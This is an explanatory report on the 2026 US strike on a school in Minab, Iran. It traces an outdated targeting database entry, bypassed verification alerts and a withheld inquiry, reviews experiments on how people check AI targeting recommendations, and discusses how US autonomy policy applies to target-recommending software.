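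The prosecutor's figure of 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus, replaced the earlier official total of 168. Airwars found independent sources for 152 of the 156 victims, so about 156 is the best estimate. Some reports say that 168 children and 14 adults died, but the prosecutor described 168 as the former total for everyone. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. Of the 120 pupils killed, 73 were boys.

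### A school in plain view

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as a single compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Reuters found the dividing wall in an image from mid-2015, more than ten years before the attack.

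There were other signs that the site was a school. Murals on its outer walls were visible in satellite images by 2018, and images from the months before the strike showed playground markings. The school had a website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and appeared in a local business listing.

The school belonged to a network for families close to the IRGC or other state institutions, and some of its pupils were children of officers at the base. Others came from the local population, most of whom are Baluch, a minority that the Iranian government often represses. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress in May that the school "is an active IRGC base". The base was the compound on the other side of the wall, and the school's ties to the IRGC did not make its pupils combatants.

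### The entry nobody corrected

The US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, oversees it. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office had pointed out long-standing deficiencies by 2020. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

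In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to MIDB, so the official entry still described a naval facility. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the staffs and agencies involved. The people who developed targets did not know it was a school.

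The analyst could perhaps have stopped the error by phoning whoever maintained the entry. But that is a poor safeguard, because it depends on one analyst knowing whom to call and on that person acting on the call. An automatic link between the two systems would have been better, or at least a rule that the owner of a record must answer every reported change.

Reviewers later examined the building several times without updating the database. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery they used was seven years old. If that is right, the age of the imagery alone doesn't explain the mistake, because an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the murals, and another analyst had spotted the change that same year. The reviewers may have been checking whether the building was still there rather than what it was used for.

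The no-strike list was a separate safeguard, because planners would have had to explain an attack on a listed school. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that people at the center knew the list was out of date. The center's work on updating the list stopped when Hegseth cut its staff.

### The warnings and the last checks

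The software staff used to develop targets had alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed these alerts and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab adds that analysts could not update all the information in time.

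An alert about old data is less useful than an alert about a school because it tells a commander that something might be wrong with a record, but not what. If most records in the database are old, the alert also appears so often that people stop reading it. Commanders still had the simple option of postponing strikes on the fixed targets with the oldest records until somebody had rechecked them. Equipment and personnel could leave the base, which was a reason to attack some of it early, but nobody has publicly explained why the first day's strikes had to include this building.

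A basic check would not have taken long. If an analyst needed 30 minutes to compare a recent satellite image with the old one and look the place up on an online map, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour shift for 50 analysts. Full verification takes much longer, but half an hour would probably have been enough to raise doubts about a building with murals, a playground and a website.

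People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The coordinates correctly located the building described in the data, so a more precise missile would have killed the same people.

Planners had at least two more chances to catch the mistake. It is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting by intelligence agencies, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. People also normally review planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice an anomaly, they can request computer vision analysis that compares images taken at different times. Nobody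 has reported that this happened here, and reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to request it. Similarly, the lawyers who scrutinise Central Command's target lists will judge a target described as a "naval facility" to be lawful unless someone gives them other evidence.

Bryant told Turse that images and initial intelligence are "just the start" of a targeter's work, and called the strike a failure of basic doctrine. But Bryant also said that forces commonly rely on outdated imagery, which suggests that they don't always make the checks doctrine requires.

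Almost nothing could have stopped the missile after launch. Ships and submarines fire Tomahawks from far away, and nobody was flying overhead to see the parents arriving at the school gate.

### An inquiry the public has not seen

Within a week of the strike, US investigators suspected American forces, and two officials told Reuters on 5 March that those forces were probably responsible. Cooper ordered a formal inquiry, led by a general from outside Central Command. Inquiries of this kind usually include sworn statements and can lead to disciplinary action. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command has held it since.

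A US official told Cohen that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's other sources were more critical. They said the military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, the last of which is a full review of the intelligence, usually by the DIA. The first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the US had hit the school, but by early July nobody had ordered the third.

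According to the official, the formal inquiry replaced that stage and the two could not run at the same time, but one of Cohen's sources said they could have. The sources also recalled that in 2025 a third-stage review had contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and that the DIA's director later lost his job. Whatever the motive, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not use it to avoid similar mistakes.

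Trump said on 7 March that Iran had bombed the school, and two days later he said he would accept the inquiry's result. In June he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. Cooper has gone further than any other official on the record. He told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and promised "full transparency", but did not accept responsibility.

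Hegseth said in June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In October, Bloomberg reported that his advisers had told staff it would be released after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Three weeks after the elections, it was still unpublished. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

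### How the account of AI's role changed

In the first days after the strike, many people suspected that Claude was involved because of the reports about the Maduro raid and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth asking how much the military had used AI in its strikes on Iran.

On 18 March Albergotti reported that people, not AI, were to blame. The base was a fixed site that analysts would have put on a target list long before the war, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter them in the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make this error, since even a simple internet search could have prevented it. His sources were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign,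 and much of what they described was normal practice rather than how this target was handled.

In April, the law professor Crootof (2026) argued in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was deeply flawed with or without AI. This kind of error was familiar, since Crootof cites research that attributed half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Crootof argues that AI adds speed and scale and makes people more confident in bad data. By July, reporters had described the unlinked databases and the bypassed warnings, two failures that did not require AI.

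Attention returned to AI in September, when Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased inquiry had described outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds staff cuts to Bloomberg's list. Its headline overstates AI's role, since the article also names other causes.

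The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, and both can be right. Albergotti's sources explained how human failure over many years left the record wrong. Bloomberg's sources also described what happened when staff used that record in a hurry. This second explanation is harder to verify while the report remains secret.

### What AI could have done wrong

Critics and officials who speak of "AI's role" in the Minab strike often mean different things. They may mean that AI chose the school, that it passed on a false record, or that its speed left too little time for checks. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

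There is little evidence that AI chose the school. The Decoder says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the Washington Post's original report said Maven generated hundreds of coordinates, and neither report names this building. The site had been in the database as a naval facility for years, and The New York Times reported that officers created the site's coordinates. Maven could still have influenced when the strike took place. According to Klare, US officials said they used Maven to identify top-priority targets, so the software may have moved the building up a list that people had written. Air Force Times reports that Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes, but no source says whether it drafted one for the school.

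AI-enabled software very probably passed on the false record, since Maven was Central Command's main targeting platform and drew on the military's databases. But a spreadsheet would have passed on the same entry, so the software mattered only if it made the old information seem more reliable, for example by placing a current-looking icon on a map beside freshly collected data. That is plausible, and the officials' complaint about heavy reliance on AI gives it some support, but no one has published what the staff saw on their screens.

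The claim about pace matters most for oversight, and it has moderate support. Cohen's and Bloomberg's sources independently described a rush, and Bloomberg's sources linked it to reliance on AI. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but he was speaking about AI targeting systems in general, not from knowledge of this strike.

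It is less clear that AI caused the rush. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in 24 hours a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper made a more modest comparison, calling the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003 (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). If he is right, US forces carried out an assault about half as large without Maven. Commanders have chosen large opening strikes for decades. AI makes these strikes easier to organise with fewer people, which leaves fewer people to notice a mistake.

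Speed also has benefits. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with making crews safer by getting intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Pilots under threat need warnings that quickly, but planners don't need to decide in seconds whether to destroy a building that has stood in the same place for years. Commanders chose to use the same pace for both, and they could have chosen differently with the same software.

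### Whether the new checks would have caught it

Central Command has responded partly by using more AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff also draw on more open-source information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before commanders authorise a strike.

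These changes would probably have produced a warning about the school in Minab. The school was easy to detect because it had a wall, murals, a playground, photographs of children and a business listing. Software that compared the database entry with any of these should have found a conflict. A village school that opened last month and has no website would be harder to detect. A warning that a target may be a school is much harder to dismiss for expediency than a warning that the data is old.

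Warnings help only if someone has time to act on them, which depends on how many there are. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten civilian buildings that the database wrongly describes as military. If the software flags nine of them and 5 per cent of the correctly described targets, analysts have about 59 warnings to examine, which is manageable before a campaign. If it flags 40 per cent of the correctly described targets, they have about 405, and commanders in a hurry may bypass them as they reportedly bypassed the old alerts. There is no public information on how often the new checks raise false alarms or what a commander must do to override a warning.

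The more basic repair would be to the database. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not remove targets by itself and cannot correct the military's authoritative records. This limit is reasonable, since an adversary could put up a fake school website to protect a missile store. But it means that even if Maven flagged a school and an analyst agreed, the official entry could still list the site as a "naval facility" when the next planner opened it. The 2019 discovery was lost in the same way. To prevent this, someone must be responsible for correcting the entry, and planners must be unable to use it until that person has finished.

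Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser who examined the Barisha case, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Central Command did ask for some after Minab, but outsiders cannot yet judge whether they were the right ones because the report that would identify the failures is still secret.

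## Experiments on how people review machine recommendations

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is right. Most of the debate about military AI concerns automation bias, but aversion can also lead to civilian deaths if the machine advises against shooting. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew overrode the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how officials and contractors had developed the software. A single accident rarely settles such a dispute, but experiments can do more to settle it because the researchers decide when the machine is wrong.

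### Friend or foe in ten seconds

Much of this research starts from a survey experiment that Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. It involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

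In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave a recommendation, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The survey described the teammate as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the aircraft was harder to identify. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

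The differences are modest, and switching was often right, since the advice was sometimes correct. The average participant had also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

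| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easy AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and trust in it. The margins of error (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public) don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

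The cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets also answered the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used chatbots. They were much better than the public at recognising the aircraft, which gave them a good reason to resist bad advice. The statistical model adjusts for this skill, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of it.

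The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, but whether it was a human or an AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the untested one. The cadets couldn't have known that, and trusting a tested system is normally sensible. But officers who respond this strongly to claims about testing, or to a confidence score, are very vulnerable to error when the claim or score is wrong.

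The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the easy AI rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure appears inflated. The 236 cadets completed 1,180 easy rounds, and an AI gave advice in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 519. The published count covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI gave the same answer from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice.

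The cadets' practice scores allow a rough correction to the count of rejections. Cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they would have disagreed with the AI at first in about 60 of the roughly 258 rounds in which it was right. They switched to the correct answer in 29, which leaves about 30 genuine rejections instead of the 229 that the study counts. That is still more than the 20 cases of automation bias, but the gap is much narrower than in the published figures.

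### What reviewers could see for themselves

People deferred much more in a simulated drone mission that Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw eight pictures in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall which mark it had carried. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time, although it had warned them that it could be wrong, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

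These participants could not check the robot's answer, because the picture no longer contained the correct one. They also never learned who had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. Someone who assumed the robot was about as accurate as they were would have had no reason to prefer either answer. The experiment shows how readily uncertain people defer to a robot, but not that they would follow a machine they knew was inaccurate.

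By contrast, video labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets who could see the evidence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed the cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The cadets aimed with a mouse and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those an object-recognition program would add. The researchers had told the cadets that the labels might be inaccurate, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

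This result is only partly reassuring, because by ignoring the software the cadets avoided its errors but also lost its help. In one set of films, the cadets were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, which meant shooting someone who posed no threat. Correct labels from the software did not measurably reduce these mistakes.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports the experiment closest to real targeting, which tested a replica of an AI decision-support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*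 (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limits.

The additional detail made people more willing to approve the strikes the software recommended, which is different from making them better at spotting bad ones. Greater willingness is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound. If the detail comes from the same false record as the recommendation, it will make the mistake more convincing.

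The findings also seem at odds with officers' reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, suggests that the participants may have been more careful because researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of reviews lasting seconds, and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation rather than a biased operator. An experiment on individual judgement would not detect such a fault.

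### Trust, expertise and time pressure

Senior officers say they are wary of AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes a conjoint experiment conducted at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. A conjoint experiment randomly varies several features of a description to measure how much each one affects people's ratings. Officers read about an imaginary military AI and rated their trust in it, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 when they were highest.

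These ratings show what kind of AI officers would want, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation, because each description stated the system's precision. A reviewer looking at a single target usually doesn't know that figure.

Medicine offers some evidence on experts under time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice from the AI. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Those with more professional experience relied on it less.

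Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias when participants have no reason to care. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies reporting the bias used online crowd workers on unfamiliar tasks. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real work found much weaker evidence of it or none.

These experiments may overstate or understate how carefully officers would check targeting recommendations. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, none of the military experiments involved real danger, and two of them tested only cadets. Officers who know that people may die might check more carefully, but after ten hours of reviewing targets they might check less carefully. The experiments also tested people one at a time, whereas in a headquarters a lawyer may catch what an analyst missed, or assume that the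 analyst has already checked.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

Crews who had to review the US Patriot air-defence system's judgements in combat shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. About a week and a half later, another Patriot missile killed the US Navy pilot Lieutenant Nathan White, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Breaking Defense reported that two of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft.

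The system had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and British investigators found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their trust in the system resembles automation bias, but it came largely from their Army training. The Army psychologist John Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

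The crews also lacked independent information. MIT Technology Review reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found the batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft. Someone else in the coalition could have told them to hold their fire. A more sceptical crew might have hesitated, but would still have had to decide without independent information.

Ding blames the accidents on a disconnect between the soldiers who used the Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. This is compatible with the panel's findings, since better software would have raised fewer false alarms and better communications would have helped crews catch the rest. The emphasis on speed also had a reason, since the Army expected heavy missile attacks and a crew that doubted every alert could have let a real missile through. The same panel called the Patriot's performance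 against missiles a "substantial success", according to SpaceNews.

### Fifty wrong nominations in a thousand

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors lets ten through, while one who catches 30 per cent lets 35 through. Closer attention could therefore prevent 25 mistaken strikes, but only if the reviewer has some way to recognise the errors.

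*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which software flags an unarmed person as a threat. An operator looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents the mistake. The video would not help if the error came from an out-of-date database entry, like the one behind the school strike in Minab.

Suppose that 30 of the 50 errors are visible in the reviewer's imagery and the other 20 come from false records that the software and the reviewer both use.

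| Reviewer | Visible errors caught (of 30) | False records caught (of 20) | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 30% of visible errors, same records | 9 | 0 | 41 |
| Catches 80% of visible errors, same records | 24 | 0 | 26 |
| Catches every visible error, same records | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 80% of both kinds, with a separate and current source | 24 | 16 | 10 |

In this hypothetical example, a reviewer with perfect attention lets through twice as many errors as one with good but imperfect attention and a separate source. More time with the same file would not change that. Which reviewer does better depends on how often the records are wrong. If false records accounted for only two of the 50 errors, perfect attention would be the better safeguard. But where false records are common, independent information matters at least as much as attention.

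Aversion can lead reviewers to reject sound nominations. If the reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 errors also rejects 10 per cent of the 950 sound nominations, he or she makes 135 rejections, 95 of them mistaken. An outsider who saw only the rejection rate of 13.5 per cent might conclude that oversight was strict. Some of the mistaken rejections could leave troops exposed to a real rocket launcher.

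### Remedies for weak review

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's may help protect their independence, but it is not enough alone. Participants in Holbrook's study and in both aircraft experiments did this, and many still deferred to the machine. These studies had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the step helped. The step also leaves a record of every case in which the machine changed a reviewer's mind. Forming a judgement from scratch takes time, so a busy headquarters might require it only for a random sample of targets and for the most dangerous strikes.

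A forced delay helps if something useful can happen during it. The British investigators thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Rosbach's results also suggest that easing time pressure would make errors smaller, though not less frequent. But waiting ten minutes does not correct an outdated record of a building. If operators only have to press a button when the delay ends, they can also start doing so out of habit. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine whose operators grew so used to unexplained error messages that they kept pressing a key to proceed, and one unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. A delay should therefore come with a specific task, such as finding a recent image from another source.

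A second reviewer is most useful with different sources and no knowledge of the first one's answer. If two people each catch 80 per cent of visible errors and work independently, only two of 50 visible errors get past both. But with the 20 false records in the example, the second reviewer would catch only about five more errors, and about 21 would still get through. Two people may also share the same habits. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, a military investigation found operators at two separate batteries at fault in the Patriot attack on the Navy jet.

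Staff could also plant false nominations among the real ones and count how many of them the reviewers catch. The experiments measure automation bias similarly, by giving people advice the researchers know is wrong. If reviewers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 80 per cent, give or take 11 points. With only ten planted errors, the margin would be about 25 points, which is too wide to be of much use. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

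The planted errors would have to include false records as well as mislabelled objects. Otherwise a team could score well while missing errors in its own database. Staff would also need a reliable way to remove every planted target before anyone could attack it.

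## US oversight rules and staff against the pace of deployment

Checks such as planted errors and second reviewers need staff, and a busy headquarters will probably skip them unless a rule requires them. The main US rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It sets strict conditions for some weapons but does not cover most software that recommends targets. While that software spread in 2025 and 2026, the Pentagon cut several offices that test new systems or study civilian harm.

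### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by who selects the target. It formally treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon but gives them separate exemptions.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | A missile homes in on a lorry that an operator picked | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles | Not required for defending bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as missiles and drones; otherwise required |
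| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon | A drone searches a valley for launchers and attacks one | Required, unless the weapon uses only non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security describes a case that the definition leaves open, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation it saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, they are doing much of what an autonomous weapon does without the review that such a weapon needs.

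The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to every class of weapon, but the directive does not define it. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a dozen missiles can't approve each shot, while planners may have weeks to study a warehouse. But the vagueness also makes a breach very hard to prove. The directive is more specific about what people need to exercise judgment: displays that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, certified training, and weapons that stay within a set time and area.

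In the senior review, three officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the research chief for the first decision and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, they check the design, including how it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they need test results, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially.

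The testing duties are wider, because they also cover semi-autonomous weapons. The directive requires developers to test weapons that contain AI under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and to check after later software changes that critical safety features still work. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* states that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, which is mistaken for AI inside weapons.

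The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the testing duties, so those would still apply. The current deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, also ordered the armed forces to adopt Maven, so the official who can waive the review is also responsible for speeding up deployment.

### A target list that needs no senior approval

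Suppose the Army has a computer-vision model that recognises rocket launchers but sometimes mistakes a farm lorry for one. If engineers install it on a drone that searches a valley and attacks what it finds, the drone must pass both stages of the senior review. If the Army instead runs the model at a headquarters, where it puts the lorry at the top of a list of possible targets, an officer can approve the target in 20 seconds and send a missile. No senior official has to review the model for this second use, even though it can make the same mistake.

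The main reason is that the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and the Pentagon can treat a program that makes lists as information software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such programs because they wrongly assume that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgement intact.

If the program were classed as part of a weapon, it would need the directive's tests but would still avoid the senior review. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes finding possible targets, pointing them out to operators and prioritizing selected ones, provided that an operator decides which to engage. General Donahue's view that Maven is a weapons system therefore matters for how the Pentagon tests it, but might not change who has to approve it.

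If the officer instead had only a veto, the software would send the strike order unless someone stopped it in time. The software and the missile together would then select and engage the target without further human input. That fits the definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the exemptions for defence do not cover an attack on a lorry. The reported new US doctrine relies on such a veto, so it could bring some targeting software under the senior review if officials read the directive this way.

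Other rules still apply to the officer's decision. The law of war and the rules of engagement cover every strike, and targeting doctrine calls for validation and legal advice. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require AI to have well-defined uses and require staff to test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) explains that the Pentagon has also reviewed since 1974 whether each new weapon could be lawfully used. But this review, again, applies to weapons, and the ethical principles do not specify which official must approve a program or what score it must reach. Legal advice on the lorry strike also does not cover how often the model mistakes lorries for launchers.

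### Deployment and oversight, date by date

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components" in a January 2026 memo, NOTUS reports. Staff cuts the following month removed about 90 per cent of the workforce at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commanders avoid civilian harm, and nine of the ten people who assessed civilian casualties for Central Command, according to Air Force Times, citing Politico. Feinberg's March memo made Maven a programme of record and pushed every service to adopt it by September, Air Force Times also reports, citing Reuters.

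In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new systems work in realistic conditions, to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. He said a review had found some of its work redundant. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

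| Date | Deployment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | | Hegseth cuts the operational test office to 46 people |
| Late 2025 | The Pentagon sets up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | |
| January 2026 | Hegseth issues the "AI-first" memo | |
| February 2026 | US forces open the Iran war with over 1,000 targets in 24 hours | Hegseth reportedly cuts the civilian-protection and casualty staff |
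| March 2026 | Feinberg makes Maven a programme of record | |
| May 2026 | Maven has more than 50,000 users | |
| 5 June 2026 | | Trump orders a new version of Directive 3000.09 |
| 10 June 2026 | | A Senate committee finishes its AI rules for the 2027 defence bill |
| 3 September 2026 | | The new directive is due |
| 16 September 2026 | | A House human rights commission holds a hearing on military AI |
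| End of September 2026 | The services' deadline for adopting Maven falls this month | |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth announces an Autonomous Warfare Command | |
| 3 October 2026 | | Standard methods for testing national-security AI are due |
| 30 November 2026 | An internal memo sets deadlines for the new command | |

As a programme of record, Maven has its own continuing budget line and no longer depends on money that officials find for it each year. This makes it harder to cancel, but should also make it easier for Congress to see what the Pentagon spends on it.

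The user count comes from the May testimony of Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, and is well below the 80,000 that CSIS had estimated. Stanley (2026) also reported a fourfold increase in users and said that Central Command now synchronises its targeting in hours instead of weeks.

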